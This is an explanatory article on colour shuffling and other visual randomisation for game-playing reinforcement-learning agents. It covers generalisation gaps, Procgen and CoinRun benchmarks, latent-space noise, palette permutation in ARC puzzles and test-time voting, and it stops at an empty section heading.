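# Colour shuffling and visual randomisation for game-playing agents: how they work and whether they help on unseen levels

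## Game levels, screens and the gap between training and test

Visual randomisation is a family of techniques for training agents that learn to play video games from the screen image. During training, the experimenter repeatedly changes the game's colours, textures or backgrounds at random but leaves the rules alone. One such technique, colour shuffling, swaps the colours already in the picture, so that a green hill under a blue sky may become a blue hill under a green sky. Researchers use these techniques because trained agents often fail on unfamiliar levels. An agent can finish every training level and then die near the start of a new one, partly because it has memorised how the training levels looked. Whether visual randomisation fixes this depends a good deal on what counts as a new level, which varies between experiments.

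### From frame to action

A game-playing agent works in a loop. The game draws a frame, a grid of coloured pixels, and the agent picks an action, such as moving right or jumping. The game then advances one step, sometimes gives a reward, and draws the next frame. In the test beds most important to this subject, a frame is 64 by 64 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, so the agent receives 12,288 numbers at every step. The numbers are not labelled as belonging to a platform or the sky. Reinforcement learning means improving play from the rewards alone, by trial and error over millions of steps.

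The policy is the function that turns a frame into a choice of action. Here it is a convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters across the picture. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of one colour, and later layers combine these responses into larger shapes and finally into a probability for each action. The network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) was the first deep model to learn control directly from raw pixels in this way, though it estimated future rewards instead of giving action probabilities. A single frame does not show how fast anything is moving, so experimenters often supply several at once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later Atari network that took in four consecutive frames.

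Most experiments on unseen levels train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The agent plays for a while with its current policy. PPO then goes over the recorded play several times, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowering the probability of the rest. At the usual setting, a clipping rule removes the benefit of moving an action's probability outside 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value in one round. If the old probability was 0.50, for example, raising it past 0.60 brings no further benefit.

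### Layout, appearance and three kinds of held-out level

Every level has a layout and an appearance. The layout is where the platforms, walls, enemies and goal are, and it determines what the agent must do. The appearance is the colours, textures, backgrounds and sprites (the small pictures that represent characters and objects). If a designer repaints the whole level, the same button presses will still finish it, but they may fail if the designer moves one pit.

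Researchers keep some levels out of training and use them only for testing. These held-out levels can differ from the training levels in appearance, layout, or both.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, trained agents on one level of CoinRun, a simple platform game, and then changed only the style of the background. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, mainly varied the layout instead, using *Sonic the Hedgehog* games. These games are divided into zones, each with its own textures and objects, and each zone is divided into acts that mostly share those textures but differ in layout. They held out single acts from zones whose other acts stayed in training, so the agent met largely familiar scenery in an unfamiliar layout. Lee and colleagues also tested agents on new appearances and layouts together, by training on 500 CoinRun levels that used half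 of the game's visual themes and testing on 1,000 different levels that used the other half.

A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of a good result on the others. An agent that had memorised a sequence of button presses for each training layout, and whose network ignored colour, would play repainted levels as well as the originals but fail on a new layout. An agent that had learned to jump whenever a pit came near, but detected pits by the brown of the surrounding ground, would cope with any arrangement of brown ground but fall into the first pit in grey ground. A technique that makes policies less sensitive to colour might help the second agent but would not help the first. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treat generalisation as a class of problems and warn more generally that progress in one setting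 could reduce performance in another.

Appearance-only tests have one great advantage, which is that a failure has only one possible source. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, put this in mathematical form for agents that act on the current frame alone. Write s for the true state of the game, o for the frame, a for the action and v for a visual style. The game draws frame o with probability O(o | s, v), and the policy picks action a with probability π(a | o). Summing over all possible frames gives the agent's behaviour in the state itself:

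P(a | s, v) = Σₒ π(a | o) · O(o | s, v)

The style v affects only how the frame is drawn, not the rules or the rewards. If a change of style lowers the agent's score, the whole loss comes from how the policy responds to the new pictures.

That inference fails when the layout changes too. The agent may have misread the scenery, or it may have read it correctly but lacked the skill the new layout required, and the score alone doesn't show which.

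### The generalisation gap

The usual measure of the damage is the generalisation gap:

gap = average score on training levels − average score on held-out levels

The gap between training and test scores can shrink mainly because an agent does worse on its training levels, so reporting the gap alone can mislead. The following scores are invented, for a version of CoinRun where a perfect score is 10. An agent trained in the ordinary way averages 9.5 on its training levels and 6.5 on held-out ones, a gap of 3.0. A second agent, trained with visual randomisation, averages 7.0 and 6.8, a gap of 0.2. The second agent's gap is 2.8 points smaller, but only 0.3 of that comes from a higher held-out score, and the other 2.5 comes from a lower training score.

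In the extreme case, an agent that presses buttons at random plays equally badly on training and held-out levels, so its gap is about zero. This is one reason Kirk and colleagues recommend using the gap to supplement the held-out score, not replace it. It also helps to measure the random player's own score. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) found that uniformly random actions average 3.28 on held-out CoinRun levels in the easier setting. The invented score of 6.5 looks less impressive against that baseline, since random play would earn about half of it.

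Keshari also notes that many experimenters never explicitly choose how the agent selects actions during testing. The policy gives each action a probability, so a tester can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most probable action. In Miner, a digging game, the same trained networks scored well above the random player when they sampled actions, but below it when they always took the most probable one. Of twelve published code bases that Keshari examined, eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample actions for the kind of agent described here, so their scores are at least comparable in that respect.

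### How unseen levels became the normal test

For years, researchers scored agents on the same games and levels used for training, so the question of a gap between training and test performance rarely came up. Nichol and colleagues described this as a tendency to "train on the test set". The standard collection was a set of Atari 2600 games. The same network design and training procedure could master many of them, but, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, a network trained for one game could not play another well. Without separate test levels, researchers could not tell whether a high score came from skill or from a memorised route.

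In OpenAI's *Retro Contest*, which ran from 5 April to 5 June 2018, entrants received training levels from the *Sonic* games, and OpenAI scored their algorithms on unseen custom levels. The accompanying benchmark by Nichol and colleagues had 58 levels, 11 of them held out for testing. In both, the agent could practise on each test level for a million timesteps, about 18 hours of play, so the scores measured how fast it learned a new level with the help of earlier experience, rather than how well it played on first sight.

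The contest drew 923 registered teams, of which 229 submitted solutions. The public leaderboard used five custom levels, and teams could watch videos of their agents playing them and adjust their algorithms to suit. To prevent the teams, as well as their agents, from fitting to the test levels, OpenAI based the final ranking on 11 other levels that skilled level designers had made for the purpose.

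Hand-made levels are scarce, and testing on a few dozen gives a noisy measurement. Later in 2018, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) addressed this with CoinRun, a game in which a program generates the levels. The paper also dropped the practice period, so the agent plays each held-out level with its network frozen, which researchers call zero-shot testing. A year later, the same group at OpenAI extended the idea to Procgen, a suite of 16 games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). Most of the evidence on visual randomisation in games comes from these two test beds or variations on them.

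### CoinRun and Procgen as test beds

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with pits and obstacles between them, some fixed and some moving. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin, and an attempt ends when the character collects it, dies or reaches 1,000 timesteps. The agent receives a picture centred on its character. In the original version, two squares painted in the upper left corner show the character's horizontal and vertical speed. The Procgen version leaves them out, which makes the game considerably harder.

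A number called a seed completely determines each level. The program uses the seed to draw a difficulty between 1 and 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles occur. The seed also determines how the level looks. Lee and colleagues count 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground, 5 characters and 9 moving obstacles. With about four billion seeds, an experimenter can set aside a fixed list for training and still have billions left for the test. Cobbe and colleagues settled on 500 training levels for comparing methods, few enough that ordinary agents visibly overfit, meaning that they fit the training levels at the expense of others.

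If 500 CoinRun training levels draw from 34 backgrounds at random, each background appears about 15 times. An ordinary held-out level therefore has a new layout but, very probably, a background the agent has already seen many times. Its combination of visual elements may still be new, since backgrounds, grounds and characters alone allow 1,020 combinations. Lee and colleagues made their test levels look much less familiar by withholding half the themes, so the two experiments should not count as the same test just because both use "unseen CoinRun levels".

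Procgen applies the same approach to 16 games, including platformers, mazes, a side-scrolling shooter and a game in which a fish grows by eating smaller fish. All use 64-by-64 colour frames and the same 15 actions. In Maze, the seed determines the walls, on grids from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. In Jumper, it determines the layout of a cave-like world, and in StarPilot, the shooter, it sets when each enemy appears. In every game, it also selects backgrounds and other artwork from a pool whose size varies by game. The designers estimate that more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable.

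There are two standard protocols, and the choice between them depends mostly on computing budget. In hard mode, Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 training levels and 200 million timesteps, which took about 24 hours per game on a graphics processor. In easy mode, they recommend 200 levels and 25 million timesteps, which took about three hours. Both remain in use. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses 500 hard levels for training, while *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses easy levels 0 to 199 for training and levels from 200 onwards for testing.

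The seed is not well suited to studying visual randomisation, though, because it sets layout and appearance together, and the standard protocol has no way to show the same maze in different colours. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues object to benchmarks that rely on seeds alone and would combine generated levels with factors that the experimenter can set directly. Cherepanov and colleagues' platform game lets the experimenter set such factors through 93 adjustable parameters. Their benchmark uses these to form 34 pairs of training and test conditions in which the background, the lighting, the character's look or some other visual property changes while the rules and rewards stay fixed.

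## Why agents learn appearance, and what randomising it is meant to change

Training rewards an agent only for doing well on its training levels. If the background helps with that, the learning algorithm will tend to use it, even though the background has no effect on the rules. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, call this observational overfitting, meaning that the agent fits features of the picture that are irrelevant to how the game works.

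Song and colleagues' clearest example comes from the *Sonic* benchmark, where the reward grows as the character moves right. They trained an agent on 47 levels and then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a frame that most affect the network's output. The maps highlighted the score and timer in the top left corner, along with clouds and background textures. They then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the same target of 5,000 reward. This worked because the game is deterministic. The same button presses always have the same consequences, so the agent can use the scoreboard as a cue for the next press. Clouds can serve as a similar cue, since they slide backwards as the character advances.

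When the experimenters covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average score on 11 held-out levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. Scores varied by about 40 between runs, so the improvement of roughly a tenth is probably real, though modest. The clouds remained visible, and the agents may still have relied on them.

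### Four levels and a fork

A simple example shows why randomising the scenery might help. Suppose a game has four training levels, each with its own background and a single fork. One path leads into a pit, and the agent earns 1 point for taking the other.

| Level | Background | Pit | Safe path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forest | Lower path | Upper |
| 2 | Desert | Upper path | Lower |
| 3 | Snow | Lower path | Upper |
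| 4 | Night | Upper path | Lower |

One policy ignores the pit and chooses a path from the background alone, going up in forest or snow and down in desert or at night. Another finds the pit and takes the other path. Both score 4 out of 4, so the rewards don't favour either policy.

On a new level set in a jungle, the lookup table has no entry, so the first policy will choose the safe path only half the time. It would do no better on a new forest level, even though the background is familiar, because the pit is as likely to be above as below. The policy that uses the pit's position still takes the safe path.

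If the game instead chooses the background at random at the start of every episode, regardless of the level, forest appears equally often in all four levels. The upper path is wrong in two of them, so the lookup table's entry for forest is right half the time, as is its entry for every other background. The background-reading policy's average score drops to 2 out of 4, while the pit-reading policy still scores 4 out of 4. Because this drop happens during training, the learning algorithm can respond to it.

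Random backgrounds only remove the reward for acting without knowing what a pit is, which the agent still has to learn. Even removing that reward depends on how the game randomises the backgrounds. If it only tinted each one slightly, the agent could still tell forest from desert and use the lookup table. The pit also has to stay visible against every background, or the better policy fails too.

Many CoinRun training levels share each background, which makes such a table harder to build, but perhaps only slightly. If the program draws each visual element evenly, about 61% of 500 training levels have a unique combination of background, ground and character.

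### Why the wrong cue gets a share of the credit

The toy case leaves open which policy an agent will learn when both earn full marks. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general difficulty: many policies can fit the observed data, while few may capture the game's underlying rules. Song and colleagues worked out what happens in a case simple enough for exact mathematics. They treat each frame as a combination of two parts:

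frame = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the true state of the game. The function f draws what looks the same in every level, such as the character and the enemies, and g_θ draws what depends on the level number θ, such as textures. Then h combines the two. The rules never change, so these levels differ only in appearance.

A version with a single number shows the problem. Let the correct action equal s, and let the agent receive two inputs, x = s and y = w·s, where w is +1 on some levels and −1 on others. On one training level with w = +1, the rule

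a = αx + (1 − α)y

gives the correct action for every value of α. On a level with w = −1, the same rule gives (2α − 1)s, which is correct only if α = 1. At α = ½ the agent does nothing at all, and at α = 0 it does the opposite of what it should.

Gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that trains neural networks, does not necessarily end at α = 1. Starting from zero, it raises both weights equally and stops at α = ½. Song and colleagues solved a larger linear problem of this kind, in which the irrelevant inputs of different levels do not overlap. Training on m levels from a zero start then gives the shared part a weight of m/(m + 1), which is ½ with one level and 10/11 with ten. For 10 state variables and 1,000 irrelevant inputs, their formula gives an expected cost on new levels of about 1.26 after one training level and 0.05 after ten, on a scale where perfect control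 scores 0 and doing nothing scores 5. Random starting weights add a further error, and gradient descent never removes part of it because no training level exposes that part.

Only the appearance varies in this problem, so m is the number of appearances, not layouts. Visual randomisation raises m without requiring new layouts, which is much of its appeal.

Networks also differ in how readily they memorise levels. Song and colleagues turned a linear control problem into images and gave three convolutional networks only the level-specific part of each image, so the networks could score only by memorising. The smallest network could memorise 30 levels but not 50. A slightly larger one could memorise 2 but not 5, and the largest could not memorise even 2. The largest also generalised best of the three in CoinRun. Some of an agent's dependence on scenery therefore comes from the design of its network,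 and a randomisation that helps one design may help another less.

### Backgrounds and the value estimate

A network can also pick up the background through its value function. PPO judges each action against an expected future reward, which the value function forecasts from each frame. The value function commonly shares most of its network with the policy, and Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that this sharing makes the policy depend on the background.

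Two levels of Ninja, a platformer in Procgen, open with the same arrangement of character, bombs and platform, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. The right first move is the same in both. However, a PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50, and a later reward counts for less. If a reward lost 1% of its value per step (a rate chosen for illustration), the 10 points at the end would be worth 7.9 at the start of the black level and 6.1 at the start of the blue one. Because the opening layouts are the same, an accurate forecast of that starting value has to rely on the background. Learning to make this forecast shapes the features that the policy uses.

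Raileanu and Fergus separate the two networks and train the policy network to predict how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour, which depends less on the length of the level. Visual randomisation addresses the same problem by changing the data. If black and blue are equally likely in both levels, colour carries no information about length, and the best forecast for either opening frame is the average, about 7.0.

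### One pixel policy, many induced policies

Cherepanov and colleagues make the aim of randomisation more precise. Their formula for P(a | s, v) averages the policy's action probabilities over all the frames that visual style v can produce for state s. They call the result the induced state policy, written here as π_v(a | s). The network computes a single pixel policy, π(a | o), but the induced state policy can differ from one style to another.

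Take the fork with the pit on the lower path. Suppose the network chooses the upper path with probability 0.95 against forest and 0.20 against purple. Under a style that always draws forest, π_v(up | s) is 0.95. Under a style that draws forest half the time and purple half the time, it is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.575

Cherepanov and colleagues prove that an agent playing from pixels in style v produces exactly the same distribution of states and actions as an agent that knows the true state and follows π_v. The proof rests on one fact: a frame can influence the future only through the action the agent takes, since the next state depends on the current state and the action alone. At each step, a single draw from π_v can therefore replace the two draws of a frame and then an action, with no change in the odds of any action. Both agents start from the same states under the same rules, so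 their histories match in distribution, step by step. With J for the expected score, it follows that

J(π in style v) − J(π in style v′) = J(π_v) − J(π_v′)

The left side is the gap between two appearances, and the right side is the difference between two policies playing the same game. At the fork, where the safe path earns 1 point, the gap is 0.95 − 0.575 = 0.375. Because whole histories match, the equivalence also holds for the distance travelled and the share of successful episodes.

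Visual randomisation is meant to make π_v the same for every v. If it succeeds, the gap is zero, though the shared policy may still be a poor one. Identical policies aren't necessary for a zero gap, though, because different policies can earn the same score.

The theorem assumes an agent that acts on the current frame alone. An agent with memory also responds to earlier frames, so its behaviour in a state depends on how it got there, and no single π_v(a | s) describes it. Even then, if performance drops when only the visual style changes, the drop must come from how the agent responds to the pictures.

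### What randomisation leaves in place

Training with random styles maximises the average of J(π_v) over the styles the experimenter samples, so performance on any other style doesn't affect the average. In the toy game, a network could learn a separate pit detector for each of the four backgrounds. It would score 4 out of 4 however often the game reshuffled those backgrounds, but it might fail on a fifth background.

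In practice, some of the skill usually carries over to new appearances, and training on a wider range helps. In Cherepanov and colleagues' platformer, agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost about 19% of their success rate on purple, lime and indigo ones, while agents trained only on black lost 99%. This is encouraging evidence for randomising colours, but it comes from plain backgrounds in one game, and the theory does not predict how far training on a given range will generalise.

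Layout can identify a level just as well as scenery can. Suppose that level 1 of the toy game has two enemies before the fork, level 2 has none, level 3 has one and level 4 has three. A policy that counts the enemies and looks up the path for that count scores 4 out of 4 in training, whatever the backgrounds. In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) describe both kinds of cue and consider those in the layout harder to remove. An agent may need to remember what it has passed to work out the current state of the game, and it can use the same memory to identify the level.

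They also prove that the best policy for a finite set of training levels may identify the level and exploit it. They compare this to speed-running, where a human player who knows a level by heart takes a running jump because the landing point is safe. A policy that relies only on the general rules has to be more careful, which can lose it points in training.

Their CoinRun experiment fits this account. An agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 out of 10 on those levels and 7.47 on held-out ones. A second agent, trained on unlimited levels, averaged 9.14 on the same 500 and 9.05 on held-out levels. When it reached the coin on the 500 levels, it took nearly five steps longer on average than the first agent, in a game where episodes last about 45 to 50 steps. The second agent generalised better but was slightly worse on the 500 levels, so more training on those levels would probably not produce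 an agent like it.

Bertran and colleagues also give an upper bound on the expected size of the generalisation gap:

expected gap ≤ C · √(2M / N)

N is the number of training levels, and C is the width of the range of possible scores. M is the mutual information between the set of training levels and the learned policy, which measures how much can be inferred from the policy about which levels it was trained on. Random scenery can reduce the part of M that comes from appearance, but it does not directly reduce the part that comes from layout, for which the obvious remedy is more training levels. The formula gives only an upper bound on the gap, so a smaller M does not guarantee a smaller gap.

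Agents may also rely on shape more than colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, including unfamiliar ones, and recorded which it reached first. Shape tended to guide the choice more than colour did. Of all the shapes and colours, agents favoured crosses most and black least. The objects were goals, so the result doesn't transfer directly to backgrounds, but it suggests that an agent deprived of colour cues might rely on the outline of a hill or the pattern of a wall, which colour shuffling doesn't change.

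### What an unfamiliar look does inside the network

In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) examined how changing a game's scenery affects a network's internal values. They used a simple side-scrolling platformer with adjustable visuals. The convolutional part of the network, called the encoder, condenses each frame into 256 numbers, and a smaller network called the policy head uses these to choose an action.

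They trained an agent with one fixed look, froze its encoder and collected the encoder's output for two sets of frames. In the first set, the look stayed fixed while the character's position and the layout varied. In the second, the game state stayed fixed while the background, extra shapes that resembled the character, or the character's own appearance varied.

The researchers compared the two sets using principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. The top ten of the 256 directions accounted for about 88% of the variation in the first set. New backgrounds shifted the average output, and 87.5% of that shift, measured as squared distance, lay along the same ten directions. The figures for the other two visual changes were 96.1% and 85.2%. The new visuals mostly pushed the encoder's usual patterns to unusual values and created few new patterns.

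The 87.5% is about what we would expect if a new background shifted each direction in proportion to its normal spread, which would put about 88% of the squared shift in the top ten. The finding does rule out a shift mainly into directions that the encoder had hardly used. It may also help explain why agents go wrong. The look never varied in the first set, so the leading directions must reflect where things were in the game, and a new background may therefore affect the policy head much as a change of position would.

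Zelezetsky and colleagues saw the same pattern in five Procgen games. They also saw it in two control tasks with real video playing in the background, where the top ten directions accounted for roughly 94% to 98% of the average shift in encoders trained on the task. For a general-purpose image network not trained on the task, the pattern held under mild changes but not under strong ones.

Their remedy, latent space perturbation, leaves the pixels alone and adds noise to the encoder's output during training:

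z′ = z + c · Σᵢ σᵢ εᵢ uᵢ

In this formula, z is the encoder's output, uᵢ is one of the leading directions, σᵢ is the usual spread along that direction, and εᵢ is a fresh random number from a standard bell curve. The sum covers four directions in the platformer and one in Procgen. The strength c sets the noise as a fraction of the usual spread, and values around 0.9 worked best in the platformer. The policy head therefore trains on shifted encoder outputs, and the encoder does not have to learn to ignore scenery.

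In the platformer, the noise raised the peak average return under unfamiliar visuals by up to 20% compared with the same kind of agent without it. The paper gives that agent's algorithm as PPO in the results but as SAC, another standard algorithm, in the appendix. Ordinary noise with equal variance in all 256 directions made agents perform worse than no noise. Zelezetsky and colleagues conclude that the choice of directions is what matters, but the two kinds of noise also differed in overall strength, so the comparison does not establish this.

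In Procgen, agents trained with the noise outperformed plain PPO on all five games tested, which were BigFish, Dodgeball, Heist, Jumper and Plunder. They clearly outperformed the other methods only in BigFish, and in Heist another method did much better. Zelezetsky and colleagues report the best noise strength and schedule for each game separately, which somewhat favours the noise in the comparison with plain PPO. Held-out Procgen levels have new layouts as well as new visuals, so the gains may not all come from better handling of the visuals.

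The method helped less when the visual change was more drastic. Zelezetsky and colleagues inverted the colours, replacing each pixel value c with 255 − c, and in another test changed the background, the distracting shapes and the character together. Both changes pushed the encoder's output partly outside the directions that had dominated training. Agents trained with the noise still beat plain SAC agents, but by a smaller margin when more of the shift fell outside those directions.

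## Colour shuffling by permuting channels and palettes

Colour shuffling changes pixels only by permuting a fixed list, which means reordering it without merging or dropping any entries. The list can be the three colour channels of a full-colour screen or the numbered colours of a palette. Two colours that differed before the shuffle therefore still differ after it, which colour jitter and random filters do not guarantee.

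### One permutation for each episode

At the start of each episode, the training program picks a random permutation σ and applies it to every frame until the episode ends. The game renders each frame o as usual, the program converts it to σ(o), and the agent receives only the converted frame. The agent's button presses go back to the game unaltered. The learning algorithm updates the policy from the recorded play before the next episode begins.

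Drawing a new permutation for every frame would give more variety, but the agent could no longer rely on colour to track objects from one frame to the next. Suppose a frame shows a red square on the left and a blue one of the same size on the right, and the next frame shows the colours reversed. If the permutation is fixed, the squares have swapped places, but if it can change between frames, they may have stood still while their colours swapped. An agent that works out speed from four consecutive frames would then often get it wrong. An agent with memory would also suffer, because learning that red doors are locked doesn't help if the locked doors are a different colour a moment later.

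If an agent sees several frames at once or remembers earlier ones, the colours must stay the same for as long as it needs to track objects. This doesn't apply to an agent that sees one frame at a time and has no memory, because it can't link objects across frames.

### Six versions of a full-colour screen

A full-colour pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, and three numbers have only 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. Take the reddish pixel (200, 50, 30). Swapping red and blue gives (30, 50, 200), a strong blue. Its brightness changes as well, since the usual formula for converting colour to grey weights the channels unequally:

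brightness = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

| Original channels, in their new order | Pixel | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green, blue (unchanged) | (200, 50, 30) | 93 |
| Red, blue, green | (200, 30, 50) | 83 |
| Green, red, blue | (50, 200, 30) | 136 |
| Green, blue, red | (50, 30, 200) | 55 |
| Blue, red, green | (30, 200, 50) | 132 |
| Blue, green, red | (30, 50, 200) | 61 |

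The red-blue swap changes the input even for an agent that sees the game in greyscale, because it makes the pixel about a third darker. No swap changes a pixel with three equal numbers, such as (120, 120, 120), so a cave drawn entirely in black, white and grey looks the same in all six versions.

Six versions may also be too few to stop an agent from memorising backgrounds. In the game with four levels and a fork, suppose the forest background is (30, 120, 40) and the desert is (210, 180, 120). No reordering of the forest's numbers produces the desert's, so every shuffled forest still differs from every shuffled desert. If the other two backgrounds are equally distinct, an agent can still get a perfect score using a lookup table with 24 entries instead of 4. Channel permutation lengthens the table but doesn't make it useless, as random backgrounds would.

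Colour shuffling could still help, since a longer table is harder to learn. Song and colleagues' linear model gives some reason to expect this, because training it on more appearances moves weight onto the features they share. But the model assumes that the irrelevant inputs of different levels do not overlap, and six recolourings of one forest share all their outlines.

### Palettes and what a permutation preserves

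Some games store each cell of the screen as a colour number from a short palette. A palette of sixteen colours has 16! permutations, or about 2.1 × 10¹³. If the experimenter keeps the background fixed and permutes nine other colours, there are 9! = 362,880 permutations. Permutations that differ only in colours the game doesn't use look the same. A game that uses only four of its sixteen colours therefore has 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 = 43,680 distinguishable versions, which is still far more than the six permutations of the red, green and blue channels.

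A palette permutation can also remove a cue that a channel permutation leaves in place. If every level has a plain background in one palette colour, and the program chooses uniformly among all permutations of the sixteen colours, each level's background is equally likely to be any of the sixteen. The agent then can't use the background's colour to tell which level it is in. If the background were striped, the agent could still use the pattern of stripes to identify the level.

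Here is a small grid before and after a permutation that turns 2 into 7, 5 into 2 and 7 into 5, and leaves the background, 0, alone:

```
before        after

0 2 0         0 7 0
2 2 2         7 7 7
0 5 0         0 2 0
```

Cells that shared a colour before the permutation still share one afterwards. The four-cell shape keeps its outline and position, the single cell is still below it, and the counts are still four, one and four. But the colour numbers lose their meaning. Colour 2 marked the large shape before and marks the single cell afterwards, so an agent that had learned to head for colour 2 would go to the wrong place. If a game's rules depend on particular colours, the permutation may remove information the agent needs.

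The network should also receive the colour numbers as labels. If it receives them as quantities, the permutation unintentionally changes the numerical difference between colours. The two colours in the grid are 3 apart before the permutation and 5 apart after it.

### Recoloured copies of ARC puzzles

Much of the published work on palette permutation uses puzzles rather than games. ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, and the harder ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver must work out the rule and produce the exact output for a new input, usually with two guesses. The puzzles have no actions or rewards, so the results are only indirect evidence about game-playing agents.

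To recolour a puzzle, the program applies the same colour permutation to all its input and output grids. "Turn the red cells blue" might become "turn the green cells yellow", which gives a new puzzle with the same kind of rule. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a widely used recipe that makes 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, combining a random colour permutation with one of the eight ways to rotate or mirror a grid. With black fixed, the 1,000 copies are a tiny sample of the 8 × 362,880 = 2,903,040 possible combinations.

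The recipe comes from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters that scored 41% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, analysed HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It found that altered copies of the puzzles improved the score significantly, but 300 copies did nearly as well as 1,000, and 30 came within 4% of the maximum, so most of the benefit, at least for this network, came from the first few dozen copies.

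In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained the 7-million-parameter Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) on 1,000 altered copies of each example. TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, against 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. Both networks trained on rotated, mirrored and shifted copies as well as recoloured ones, and neither set of results isolates the effect of recolouring. ARC Prize lists the effect of colour swaps among its open questions. The ablation is therefore good evidence that altered copies help in general, but rather weak evidence that colour permutation does.

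The same networks also receive an identifier that specifies the puzzle and its alteration, which a game-playing agent would not have. They do not receive the puzzle's example pairs alongside the test input, so they have to learn from training what each identifier stands for. When *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) replaced the correct identifier with a blank or random one, TRM's accuracy fell to zero. A network like this can learn a separate response for each labelled recolouring without becoming invariant to colour changes.

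The networks also train on the example pairs from the test puzzles, though never on the test answers. ARC Prize trained HRM on those puzzles alone, without the 560 others in its usual training set, and it still reached 31%. Training this way is closer to practising a level before being tested on it than to playing a held-out level.

*Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) compares recolouring with a more demanding kind of extra data, the new synthetic examples that Re-ARC supplies for the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Adding these examples noticeably improved the score. The paper's explanation is that colour permutation and rotation mainly teach a network to ignore labels and positions, while the new examples teach it more about each puzzle's rule. In games, this is roughly the difference between recolouring old levels and building new ones.

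How the program draws the permutations may matter too. In mvakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) matched TRM's score after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. An earlier version used one colour permutation for a whole pass through the data. The new version drew a permutation for each example and needed far fewer altered copies. It also left colours that appear only in a puzzle's outputs unchanged, probably because the recoloured input would not show what those colours had become. But mvakde changed the architecture, the optimiser and much else at the same time, so the result does not show how much the new colour shuffling helped.

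### Voting over permuted copies

The solver can also use recoloured copies at test time. It runs the network on many altered versions of the test input, undoes the alteration in each answer and submits the most common result. For the small grid above, undoing the permutation means turning 7 back into 2, 2 into 5 and 5 into 7. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) calls this procedure "Augment Inference Reverse-Augmentation and Vote".

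Suppose the network solves two of five recoloured copies correctly and gets the other three wrong in three different ways. The correct answer wins with two votes, even though most of the network's answers were wrong. Voting doesn't help if the network makes the same mistake in every colouring, because that mistake gets all the votes.

*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) describes a version of TRM's procedure that uses about 880 copies and ranks candidate answers by votes and average confidence. In *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2025), Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues generated about 180 candidate answers per puzzle and scored each one by the probability their network assigned it across several transformed views of the puzzle. Their complete system reached 27.08% on ARC-AGI-2.

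*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* reports that voting over 1,000 altered copies of a puzzle raised TRM's first-guess accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 by 10.75 percentage points compared with a single run on the unaltered puzzle. ARC Prize describes the effect of voting in HRM as limited and found that altered copies mattered more in training. Networks trained on many copies lost relatively little accuracy when the vote used fewer copies. The two findings may not conflict, because they come from different networks and using fewer copies is a milder change than removing the vote.

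A game-playing agent could use the same idea by averaging its action probabilities over the six channel orders:

π̄(a | o) = (1/6) · Σ_σ π(a | σ(o))

Reordering the channels of o only rearranges the terms of the sum, so the averaged policy behaves identically in all six versions, but it may still be a poor policy. Suppose that at the fork, a network takes the safe path with probability 0.95 in the original colours and 0.20 in each of the other five versions. The average is (0.95 + 5 × 0.20) / 6 = 0.325, so the agent now plays much worse in the colours it was trained on. The network needs to be trained on shuffled frames first, so that most of the six terms are good. With sixteen palette colours, the agent could average over only a small sample of the permutations, so the symmetry would be approximate.

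### Networks with colour symmetry built in

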